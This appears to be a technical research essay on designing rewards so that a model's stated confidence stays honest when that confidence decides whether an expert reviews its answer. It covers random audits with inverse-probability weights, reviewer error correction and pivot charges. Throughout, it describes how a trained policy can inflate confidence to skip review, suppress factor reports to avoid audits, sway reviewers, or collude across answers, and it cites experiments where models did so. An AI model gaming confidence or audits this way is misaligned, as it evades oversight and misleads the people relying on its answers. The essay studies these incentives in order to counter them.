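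De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest another way to fill such gaps. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the trainer treats that decision as the outcome. They tried this on the first referrals of 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which cases to investigate. The method assumes these consistent decisions are correct, which is often reasonable for experienced professionals. The equivalent in a review pipeline would be to count every confident answer as right. But there the policy being trained selects which answers get reviewed, and the purpose of grading is to find out whether its confidence is justified.

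The trainer can also assume nothing about the missing outcomes and work out the range of possible results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this for comparisons of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. For the 900 answers under honest reporting, the expert would find about 390 of the 600 reviewed drafts right, and the other 300 could all be right or all wrong. The accuracy of the drafts could then be anything from 43% to 77%, far too wide a range to train on. A precise estimate requires stronger assumptions, including that every case has some chance of being observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this assumption rarely reasonable under selective labels, since some cases never get a label, but in a review pipeline the trainer can make it true by giving every answer some chance of review.

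### Random audits with a known probability

The trainer can fix this by sending unreviewed answers to an expert at random, with a probability q set in advance, and dividing each score from these audits by q, a method called inverse-probability weighting. At q = 0.05, an unreviewed answer has a 5% chance of an audit and its score is multiplied by 20 if audited, so its expected contribution is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times its ordinary score. Reviewed answers always have a grade and keep a weight of 1. If the expert's verdicts are right, the expected penalty is then the full Brier penalty, whatever confidence the policy reports.

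The next table gives the expected penalty for an answer with a true chance of 0.7.

| Stated confidence | No audits | 5% audits, no weights | 5% audits, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (reviewed) | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.30 |

Audits without weights hardly change the incentive, because a policy that escapes review still avoids 95% of the penalty. With weights, the honest report again has the lowest expected penalty. A constant in the score is also harmless again if it has the same weight as the rest. The audit rate can depend on the stated confidence, say 10% just above the threshold and 2% near certainty, as long as it is never zero and each weight matches its rate.

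Audits need little expert time, but their estimates are noisy. With honest reports, 300 of the 900 answers skip review, so auditing 5% of them adds about 15 checks to the 600 reviews. If 1,000 unreviewed answers have an honest confidence of 0.9, 900 are right and the total Brier penalty is 900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81 = 90, or 0.09 per answer. A trainer who checks a random 50 expects to find 5 errors, which gives the correct total when scaled up: 20 × (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) = 90. But the trainer could easily find anywhere from 2 to 8 errors, which would put the estimated penalty per answer anywhere from 0.042 to 0.138. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.033, while overstating an answer's confidence by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty.

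Detecting small overstatements is slow for the same reason. By the earlier calculations, finding a gap of 0.05 takes between 750 and 2,400 graded answers. At a 5% audit rate, collecting that many takes 15,000 to 48,000 unreviewed answers.

Corbin and colleagues tried this repair on hospital data. They trained three models to predict the results of common blood tests and simulated an alert that advised doctors not to order a test with a predictable result. The alerts removed those tests' results from the data, so the AUROC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% too low. The researchers then withheld a random 5% of the alerts and gave the resulting cases a weight of 20. The weighted estimates matched the true AUROC at every alert threshold, on average over 1,000 simulated runs, but became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. This is good evidence that weighting recovers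 a fixed model's performance, but the simulations didn't test using the weighted scores as a reward.

### Clipping and standardising the weighted rewards

In training, the noise affects every answer. An answer stated at 0.9 usually goes unreviewed and gets a penalty of zero, but an audited error gets 20 × 0.81 = 16.2. If the true chance of being correct is also 0.9, the penalty's variance is about 23 times as large as it would be if every answer were checked. Reinforcement learning systems often limit large rewards, and the usual methods for doing so can undo the correction that the weight of 20 provides.

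One such method is clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Any audited error above the threshold has a weighted penalty of at least 12.8, which clipping reduces to 1 whether the policy reported 0.8 or 1.0. The weighted penalty for a right answer still falls from 0.8 at a report of 0.8 to zero at 1.0, so reports above the threshold should drift towards 1. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a report of 1.0 then has an expected penalty of 0.015, the same as with no weights, compared with 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7.

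Another method standardises rewards within a group of responses to the same question, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a group has 32 responses, all above the threshold, and only one is audited, so the other 31 get zero. The audited response then gets a standardised reward of −√31, or about −5.6, however large its penalty was. Training therefore discourages a right answer stated at 0.8 as strongly as a wrong one stated at 1.0.

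A trainer can avoid both problems by randomly selecting questions to check instead of responses. Before the policy answers, the trainer picks a random 5% of questions, has an expert establish the right answer to each, and grades every sampled response to those questions. The confidence reward uses only these grades, so every response has the same weight and no large multipliers are needed. Grades from ordinary reviews of other questions must be excluded from the confidence reward because they would reintroduce the selection. This leaves some grades unused, and the policy still gets confidence training on only one question in twenty.

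### Decision markets

Economists found the same gap in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each possible action, the decision maker picks an action, and the market scores only the forecasts for that action. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns zero because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she falsely says that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, and she earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

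Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule gives traders in such a market a reason to be honest, even one forecast at a time. Chen and colleagues then showed that strict properness requires the decision maker to choose at random and give every action a positive probability. Frongillo and Kash's general formula divides the part of the score that depends on the outcome by the probability of the chosen action, which is the weighting used for audits.

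This requirement is hard to accept in a decision market, where the company must sometimes invest in the worse technology. It is much easier to accept in a review pipeline, because an audit never forces anyone to use a worse answer and takes only the expert's time.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to avoid random choices. The decision maker asks a single expert which action to take, instead of asking for forecasts, and rewards her according to the result. But this assumes the result of the chosen action is always visible. When a policy recommends letting its answer stand, nobody sees whether the answer was right.

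It is still possible to get honest routing without audits. Frongillo and Kash's formula allows it if the curve of expected rewards for honest reports is flat wherever the outcome goes unseen. For example, let a reviewed draft earn

(0.8 − y)² − (r − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right draft and 0 for a wrong one, and let unreviewed answers earn zero. The expected reward for a reviewed draft is (0.8 − p)² − (r − p)². If p is below 0.8, this is positive for an honest report. If p is above 0.8, it is negative for any report that leads to review. The troublesome constant K has become (0.8 − y)², which depends on the outcome. Reports above the threshold all earn the same, so training doesn't make them accurate, but each answer takes the right route.

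Under this scheme, the policy earns more for worse drafts. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.64, while an honest answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.01. No other formula avoids this. Unreviewed answers earn the same whether they are right or wrong, so the reward curve is flat above the threshold. A proper scheme needs a convex curve, and a convex curve that is flat above the threshold can't rise below it. If the scheme also never rewards worse answers more, the curve can't fall either, so it is flat everywhere and the policy gains nothing from honesty or good answers. To reward both, a trainer has to grade some unreviewed answers.

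### Audits of the reasons a model gives

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* applies this reasoning to language models that report how much each factor in a question influenced their answer. A factor's true influence is the chance that replacing it changes the answer. To audit a factor, the researchers replace it three times and measure the share of replacements that change the answer. They then apply a Brier penalty to the gap between this share and the reported influence.

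If auditors divide a fixed budget in proportion to the reported influences, an honest report can be penalized because three replacements give a noisy measurement. An honest report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.083, when the factor is audited. A report of zero avoids both the audit and the penalty. The paper proves that reporting zero for everything scores higher than reporting honestly when at least two factors have an influence strictly between 0 and 1. Its hiring example doesn't quite show this because all the influences there are 0 or 1, so the measurement has no noise and honest reports score as well as reports of zero.

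Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditors check has the same effect as the constant K. For a factor with no influence, the model then receives the bonus minus the squared report, so it gains by claiming a small influence. In the paper's simulation, the highest-scoring false claim was about 0.39.

If audit chances don't depend on the reports and every factor has some chance of an audit, honesty is the only best report. The paper also considers a compromise that spreads a share of the audit budget, called the floor, evenly over all factors and allocates the rest according to the reports. It proves that honesty beats reporting all zeros when the floor is large enough. The researchers recommend a floor of 10%, but the minimum depends on the factors' influences. The formula gives about 4% if every factor has an influence of 0.9, and 25% if every factor has an influence of 0.5.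 The proof doesn't cover partial distortions, which the researchers tested only numerically.

In a simulation using influences measured in 4,000 test cases, an agent always chose the report with the highest expected score. Under proportional audits, it reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and the other 36.9% as zero. It reported all factors truthfully with fixed audit chances, and about 98% with a 10% floor. The logarithmic score gave nearly the same results as the Brier score, so the audit rule caused the untruthful reports.

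The researchers also tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward of each option, the models almost always suppressed their reports under proportional audits and reported truthfully under fixed ones. This is a weak test of strategic behaviour, because the models only had to pick the largest number from a list. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. In repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they suppressed more under proportional audits, but the researchers treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect. They did not train any model on these rewards, so we don't know whether training would teach the same behaviour without a list of expected rewards.

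A factor report, like a confidence report, affects whether anyone checks it. But claiming high influence for a factor makes an audit more likely, while stating high confidence in an answer avoids review. Factors also share one audit budget, so claiming less influence for one factor moves audits to the others, whereas a review threshold applies to each answer separately.

The larger difference is noise. An answer is either right or wrong, so even an honest report of 0.5 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, three times the penalty for the factor. The policy therefore gains more by avoiding the check, and an unweighted floor of 10% is far too low. For an answer with a true chance of 0.5, honesty has a lower expected penalty than reporting 0.8 only if auditors check more than 74% of unreviewed answers, and for a true chance of 0.7 they must check more than 95%. Weighting removes this difference.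 It would also make any positive floor sufficient to deter both partial distortions and silence in factor reports.

### When the experts have a backlog

A deployed pipeline must also estimate how reliable each confidence level is, using labels that arrive late. In the queue model of Saketos and colleagues, only answers deferred to the expert get labels, and only once the expert reaches them. Each deferral therefore provides information but lengthens the wait for later cases.

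A system that uses the observed accuracy at each confidence level as its estimate can make an early error that it never corrects. Suppose that answers at some level are correct 70% of the time, and the system sends answers to the expert when their estimated accuracy is below 80%. There is a 17% chance that the first five reviewed answers are all correct. If they are, the system estimates an accuracy of 100%, stops sending these answers to the expert, and receives no more labels that could correct the estimate. An underestimate does get corrected, because the system keeps sending those answers to the expert.

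Saketos and colleagues base each decision on a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as labels come in. With 10,000 rounds planned, five right answers out of five give a lower estimate of only about 0.10. Passing 0.8 would take 52 right answers in a row. If every confidence level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

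This works without random audits because the model is fixed and the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. During training, that accuracy can change. Once the system stops reviewing answers with a confidence of 0.9, the policy can learn to report 0.9 on weaker answers, and there will be no labels to reveal it. Some audits therefore have to continue at every confidence level throughout training.

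When the review queue is full, no answer can go to the expert, so the audit probability drops to zero and no weight can make up for the missing grades. The trainer can prevent this by reserving some expert time for audits, even while ordinary reviews wait.

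## When the reviewer is wrong or is swayed by the stated confidence

Weighted audits make up for missing verdicts, but the verdicts themselves can be wrong. Suppose the expert rejects 5% of right drafts and approves 20% of wrong ones. If a draft has a chance p of being right, the expert approves it with probability

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p.

When a proper score is computed from the reviewer's verdicts, the policy gets its best expected score by reporting the chance that the reviewer will approve the draft, even if that differs from the chance that the draft is correct. For example, if a draft has a 0.60 chance of being correct but a 0.65 chance of being approved, the best report is 0.65.

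These errors pull every report towards 0.80, the only value they leave unchanged. An answer with a true chance of 0.50 gets a report of 0.575, and one with a true chance of 0.95 gets 0.91. The review threshold happens to be 0.80, so the errors don't change which answers go to review. If the expert approved 40% of wrong drafts, answers with a true chance above 0.73 would skip review. If she rejected 15% of right drafts and approved 5% of wrong ones, answers with a true chance of up to nearly 0.94 would go to review.

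The expert's mistakes can also change which answer the policy gives. Suppose one draft has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the expert would approve it 40% of the time if it were wrong. Another has a 0.68 chance of being right, but she would approve it only 5% of the time if it were wrong. If she would reject either draft 5% of the time when it is right, she approves the first with probability 0.73 and the second with 0.66. A reward for approval therefore favours the first draft, even though it is less likely to be right.

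### Correcting for known error rates

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to remove the distortion when the trainer knows the error rates. Let A be the penalty after an approval and R the penalty after a rejection. The trainer chooses them so that right and wrong drafts each receive their proper penalty on average:

- right draft: 0.95A + 0.05R = S(r, 1)
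- wrong draft: 0.20A + 0.80R = S(r, 0).

The solution is

A = [0.80·S(r, 1) − 0.05·S(r, 0)] / 0.75 and R = [0.95·S(r, 0) − 0.20·S(r, 1)] / 0.75.

For other error rates, 0.75 becomes 1 − e₁ − e₀, where e₁ is the share of right drafts the expert rejects and e₀ is the share of wrong drafts she approves. The next table checks the Brier version on the draft with a true chance of 0.60 of being right, which she approves 65% of the time.

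| Score | Stated confidence | Penalty if approved | Penalty if rejected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.2300 |
| Uncorrected | 0.65 | 0.123 | 0.423 | 0.2275 |
| Corrected | 0.60 | 0.147 | 0.413 | 0.2400 |
| Corrected | 0.65 | 0.103 | 0.503 | 0.2425 |

The correction makes 0.60 the better report again, with the same expected penalty as under an error-free expert. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer must be corrected in the same way, so an approved draft earns 1.07 instead of 1, and a rejected draft loses 0.27.

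The correction makes the scores noisier, because it widens the gap between the two penalties by a factor of 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀). Here the factor is 1.33, which raises the variance by 78%. If the expert got 45% of both kinds of draft wrong, the factor would be 10. At 50%, no correction could help, because her verdicts would carry no information.

### When the error rates are wrong or vary by topic

Liu and Chen assume that an expert's error rates are the same on every task. The next table shows what happens to a draft with a true chance of 0.60 when the trainer corrects for rates of 5% and 20% on every topic.

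| Topic | Right drafts rejected | Wrong drafts approved | Best report, uncorrected | Best report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the expert | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| As the trainer assumed | 5% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hard for the expert | 5% | 40% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The correction introduces a distortion on the easy topic and removes only a small part of the existing distortion on the hard one. A policy that can tell the topics apart will learn to misreport its confidence differently on each.

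Experts are also likely to err more often on the answers sent to review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker checked the same sentences and gave its confidence in each verdict. The workers' majority vote was wrong on 29% of the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, compared with about 18% of the rest. Specialists might do better on both groups, but their error rate on a random sample of answers would probably understate their error rate on those sent to review.

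The trainer can measure the rates on drafts whose correctness a panel has already settled. With 100 wrong drafts, an estimate of the 20% rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An estimate of 24% would lower the best report in the example from 0.60 to 0.58, which is tolerable, but each topic needs its own sample. *Replication Markets* (2020), which scores forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in outcome with known error rates.

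Liu and Chen estimate the rates without a panel. Three experts judge each draft, and the trainer records how often a given expert approves, how often a given pair both approve, and how often all three do. If 70% of drafts are right and the experts have the error rates above, these shares are 72.5%, 64.4% and 60.3%. Given the 70%, the trainer can use the three shares to recover the error rates of 5% and 20%. However, the method assumes that the experts err independently. If all three approved the longest 70% of drafts without reading them, every share would be 70%, and the same equations would give error rates of zero.

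### A reviewer who leans towards the number

If the expert sees the stated confidence, it can influence her verdict, and the report then changes the outcome it is scored against. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

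Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an outcome that drifts towards the forecast. Applied to an otherwise accurate expert, the chance of approval is

(1 − α)p + αr,

where α measures how far she leans towards the number. Under the Brier score, the best report is p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α), as long as α is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. Under RLCR, the same calculation gives (1 − α)p/(1 − 2α), capped at 1.

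| True chance p | Brier, α = 0.1 | Brier, α = 0.2 | RLCR, α = 0.1 | RLCR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The Brier penalty is smaller for predictable outcomes, so the policy gains by pushing the reviewer's verdict towards whichever outcome is already more likely. RLCR also rewards approval, so the policy overstates its confidence at every level. At α = 0.2, any answer whose true chance of being correct is 0.60 or more skips review.

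Chan proves that no strictly proper score of the usual symmetric kind, which treats the two outcomes alike, avoids this except at p = 0.5. Slightly overstating the honest confidence barely changes a proper score but makes approval more likely, which helps the policy whenever approval earns more than rejection at the same confidence. Approval always earns more under RLCR, and this same property stops the policy from answering wrongly on purpose.

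*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that scores built from exponentially growing curves can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the curve e^(20r) keeps the gap between the report and the chance of approval to 0.01 when α is 0.2. But the expected loss from a small misreport is then about 3,000 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, so the less confident answers would have little effect on training. The paper proves that every score with such a guarantee penalizes misreports this unevenly.

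### What people do with a model's confidence

Jain and colleagues tested ten ways of helping human raters, which showed them different amounts of the fact-checker's output. Explanations, labels and confidence scores led raters to rely on the fact-checker too much, but search results and quoted evidence alone did not. When humans with this evidence judged the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least certain about and the fact-checker judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the humans had no help and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

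This confidence was the fact-checker's confidence in its own verdict, not a policy's confidence in its own answer. The finding also concerns explanations, labels and confidence together, so it supports a positive α but doesn't measure it.

Automated raters also favour high stated confidence. The reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* did so even when stated confidence was the only difference between two responses.

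### Hiding the number until the verdict is in

The direct fix is to record the expert's verdict before she sees the stated confidence, which makes α zero. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Once her verdict is recorded, the expert can look at the stated confidence and recheck a surprising case, as long as the trainer uses her first verdict for scoring.

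Removing the number doesn't remove every sign of confidence. A draft that begins "I'm not certain, but" still reveals doubt, and *Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters mark down hedging. Sending a draft to review also reveals doubt, so an expert who knows that she receives only doubtful drafts may become too suspicious of all of them. If audited drafts are mixed into the same queue without a label, she can't tell which ones they are, but she may then judge good drafts by a standard meant for doubtful ones.

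Hiding the stated confidence also doesn't make an improper scoring rule proper. One method in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* deletes the confidence before the reward model scores the response, then adds 2 × (score − running average score) × (confidence − 0.5). This lowered calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF. But the added term is linear in the confidence, so the best report is 1 for answers expected to score above the running average and 0 for the rest, as with the absolute-gap penalty.

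If the expert must see the number, a second verdict can help. Let z be 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and charge the penalty

(r − z₁)(r − z₂)

on verdicts from two experts who judge the draft separately. This is the two-outcome case of a formula that Boeken and colleagues prove proper for independent outcomes. Two verdicts on one draft aren't independent, since both depend on whether it is right, but the formula still works under Chan's drift. Whether the draft is right or wrong, each expert's average gap is 1 − α times the true gap, so the expected penalty is (1 − α)² times the ordinary Brier penalty. The true chance is the best report again, and the trainer doesn't need to know α. This repairs only the confidence penalty, because any separate reward for approval still rises with the stated number.

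The trainer could also change how the policy learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who fits each new forecast to the outcomes of the last one, treating those outcomes as fixed, can settle on a report that matches the outcomes it produces. In a review pipeline, the trainer would use supervised training to fit the confidence to recorded verdicts, without rewarding the policy for influencing them. With α = 0.2 and a true chance of 0.60, a report of 0.90 would move to 0.66, then 0.61, then 0.60. But when reports strongly influence outcomes, several different reports can each match the outcomes they produce. In the paper's example, a newspaper predicts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate.

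### Scoring against peers, with and without spot checks

When no verdict is reliable enough to serve as the outcome, peer prediction scores each report by comparing it with other people's reports on the same item. For example, two experts, each with the error rates of 5% and 20%, might be paid for their verdicts on a set of drafts, 70% of which are right. The simplest scheme pays 1 when they agree. A refined version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, measured on unrelated drafts.

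| What both experts do | Pay for agreement | Pay for agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Approve everything | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Approve the longer half of the drafts | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If careful checking takes little effort, each row is an equilibrium, meaning neither expert gains by changing her behaviour alone. The refined version makes blanket approval unattractive, but the experts can still coordinate on something easy to see, such as length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no scheme can guarantee that honest checking is the equilibrium everyone prefers if it uses only the reports and no knowledge of how they are distributed.

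Their alternative is to have a trusted grader check some items at random. The expert's pay depends on agreement with the grader for checked items and is fixed for the rest. Her colleagues' behaviour no longer affects her pay, so careful, honest checking can be her best choice whatever they do. The grader can make errors, as *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) also allows, but careful work must still raise her pay for agreement by enough to outweigh the effort.

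In the example, suppose a careful review takes effort worth 0.02. Against an error-free grader, careful verdicts earn 0.315 beyond chance and verdicts based on length earn nothing, so the trainer needs to check only 0.02/0.315, or about 6%, of drafts. If experts were instead rewarded on unchecked drafts for agreeing with each other beyond chance, the trainer would have to check about 49% before careful review was as worthwhile as approving the longer half. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed, and they find that all the applicable schemes they know of meet those conditions. They also report that the simple version worked well over three years in a large class where students graded each other.

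The trainer can also use peers' reports in place of the outcome when scoring the policy's own confidence. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes two methods that build a stand-in outcome from other forecasters' predictions. Surrogate scoring corrects the stand-in for estimated error rates, while proxy scoring uses it directly and so requires it to be unbiased. Liu and Chen's version gives a score of zero when the estimated rates show that the peers' reports are uninformative, as when peers always say "right". With this version, the trainer also needs to know whether more than half of the answers are right to distinguish honest peers from peers who reverse every report.

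*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) scores journal reviewers by comparing them in pairs. Its proof assumes that reviewers share the same prior beliefs, update them correctly, maximise their expected score and can't influence each other. In the experiments, scored reviewers were more accurate than reviewers with no direct incentive. Surrogate scoring relies on the peers being independent, which is doubtful if they are other language models trained on similar text. A mistake they all share would count as a right answer, and the policy would score highest by stating it with high confidence.

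## Reward terms and penalties that cancel the stake in review

If a policy gains 0.01 whenever an answer goes unreviewed, the trainer can subtract 0.01 from the reward for every unreviewed answer. Only the proper score then depends on the report, so the policy again does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out the general rule. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks too likely, in which case she rents a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it, so a proper score alone leaves him a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor should pay him

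S(r, y) − u(d, y),

where S is a proper score counted as a reward, d is the decision that his report r leads to, and u(d, y) is his own gain from that decision when the outcome is y. His gain and the deduction cancel, which leaves S. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's decision rule. The mayor only has to promise that, whatever she decides, she will deduct what the forecaster gains from the decision. A trainer can therefore move the review threshold during training without giving the policy a new reason to misreport.

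With a fixed stake, the deduction is the same for right and wrong answers, so the trainer can apply it without grading them. If unreviewed right answers earn 1 and all others earn nothing, the deduction applies only to right answers, so the trainer has to identify them. This deduction also cancels the whole reward for being right. To restore that reward, the trainer would have to reward every right draft, reviewed or not, as RLCR does.

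### When the trainer only roughly knows the stake

Boutilier's basic rule assumes that the designer knows exactly what the reporter gains. A developer who wrote a bonus into the reward knows its size, but could also delete it. Compensation is more useful for stakes that nobody intended, such as the higher scores a learned reward model gives to answers that went out without delay, but these stakes are harder to measure.

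Suppose the trainer takes answers with a 0.8 chance of being right, sends a random half of them to review, and compares the two groups' average rewards. If right drafts earn 1 and wrong ones 0 on top of the stake, each group needs about 320,000 answers to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.001. Where the reward allows it, scoring each draft both with and without review would avoid most of this noise.

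Boutilier shows that if the designer knows each of the reporter's gains to within δ, the reporter can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The bound falls to δ if the designer always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. The next table applies this to a stake of 0.01 and the 900 evenly spread answers, with a Brier penalty of weight 1 on every draft. The last column adds errors and reviews, counting each review as 15% of a wrong answer.

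| Deducted | Stake left over | Answers the policy misreports | Answers on the wrong route | Cost, in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.700 to 0.800 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.768 to 0.800 | 63 | 1 |
| 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.778 to 0.800 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 0.0100 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0105 | −0.0005 | 0.800 to 0.822 | 45 | 0.5 |

A deduction that is 5% too small still leaves more than a fifth of the original misreports, because the range shrinks only with the square root of the leftover stake. But those misreports do only a twentieth of the original harm, because they are all close to the threshold, where review is worth about what it costs. Boutilier makes the same point in general terms: decision makers are nearly indifferent between two options at the boundary between them. The argument fails if the threshold is in the wrong place, because review can then be worth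 much more than it costs for answers just above or below it.

Any leftover stake, however small, still makes it worthwhile to overstate confidence in some answers just below the threshold. Boutilier suggests removing the jump at the threshold by deciding at random whether to review an answer, with a probability that changes smoothly with the reported confidence. Under the S-shaped review rule from the earlier example, a leftover stake of 0.0005 would inflate reports by less than 0.001. But that rule also misroutes many answers. Over the 900 answers, the loss from random routing would equal that from about 19 wrong answers, nearly twice the loss from leaving the stake in place.

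### Paying for the answer that loses its place

Many pipelines review a fixed number of answers instead of every answer below a fixed confidence threshold. Whether an answer gets reviewed then depends on how its stated confidence ranks against the others, so each report also affects whether other answers get reviewed.

Economists handle this with the pivot charge, from work by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in the early 1970s. It charges each participant for what its presence takes away from everyone else. Zhou and colleagues use it where a coordinator gives limited attention to the most confident agents. Suppose three agents have candidates with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being right, the coordinator selects two agents, and a selected agent earns 1 if its candidate is right. With honest reports, the first two are selected and each is charged 0.6, because if either were absent, the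 third would be selected and earn 0.6 on average. If the third agent claims 0.85 to displace the second, it earns 0.6 on average but is charged the 0.8 that the second would have earned on average.

In a review pipeline, the scarce resource is expert review, and it goes to the least confident answers. Its value is the improvement the expert makes, so the charge has to be recalculated from that improvement. The policy gets credit for the final answer, even if the expert wrote it. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time can review two of the four answers in the running example. She reviews the ones with confidence 0.50 and 0.70. If either were absent, she would review the one at 0.85 in its place and raise that answer's chance of being right by 0.10, so each reviewed answer is charged 0.10.

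| True chance p | Earned without review | Pivot charge if reviewed | Earned with review | Route after an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.85 | expert |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.85 | expert |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.70 | stands |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | stands |

The charges in the last two rows are higher because those answers would displace the one at 0.70, which gains more from expert review. In general, the charge is the expert's accuracy minus the confidence of the displaced answer. If that confidence is 0.80, the charge is 0.15, which is the break-even charge from the deferral losses. The pivot charge therefore equals the break-even charge at whatever cutoff the workload produces.

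Zhou and colleagues fix each candidate before the agents report, but in training the policy also writes the drafts it reports on. The trainer therefore has to add the full RLCR reward for each draft, as with the break-even charge, so that nonsense doesn't earn more than an answer honestly reported with low confidence.

The other complication is that one policy writes all the answers. In the example, a reviewed answer's reward equals the stated confidence of the answer it displaced. Overstating that confidence as 0.95 instead of 0.85 raises the reward of both reviewed answers by 0.10 and adds only 0.01 to the Brier penalty. If the trainer rewards the batch as a whole, training will favour this overstatement. It should matter much less if each reward affects only the response that earned it, or if the trainer calculates the charge from an older model's reports. This amounts to collusion, which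 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge their scheme doesn't cover.

### What models reported when selection paid

Zhou and colleagues' full scheme deducts the agent's benefit from being selected, adds the pivot charge, and checks a random share of all candidates. The weighted results of those checks determine the reward for a right candidate and a Brier score. Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme on 200 web-search tasks with six agents each, two running Qwen3-8B, two Qwen3-4B and two DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The coordinator selected the two most confident agents. Selection was worth 1 point and the Brier score had a weight of 1, so almost any overstatement that won a place gained the agent at least as much as it lost in Brier score. Relative to the penalty, this stake is 100 times as large as in the running example.

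In the first experiment, the models read about the payoffs but had no help calculating them. Rewarding selection raised stated confidence by 0.218, and 95.8% of the agents that had been below the cutoff crossed it. Adding the Brier score cut the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed, so a smaller average inflation can cause much of the same distortion in selection.

In the second experiment, the models could see the expected payoff of every report they were allowed to make, though not which was highest.

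| Reward | Average gap from initial confidence | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | Tasks with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Benefit deducted, Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full scheme with pivot charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Compensation worked here, and models chose the honest report more often under the simpler of the two compensated schemes. But the prompt gave each model its initial confidence and a list of payoffs, and the honest report had the highest payoff under both schemes. The experiment shows that models mostly follow payoffs they can read, but not whether training on the same rewards would make them report honestly without the list.

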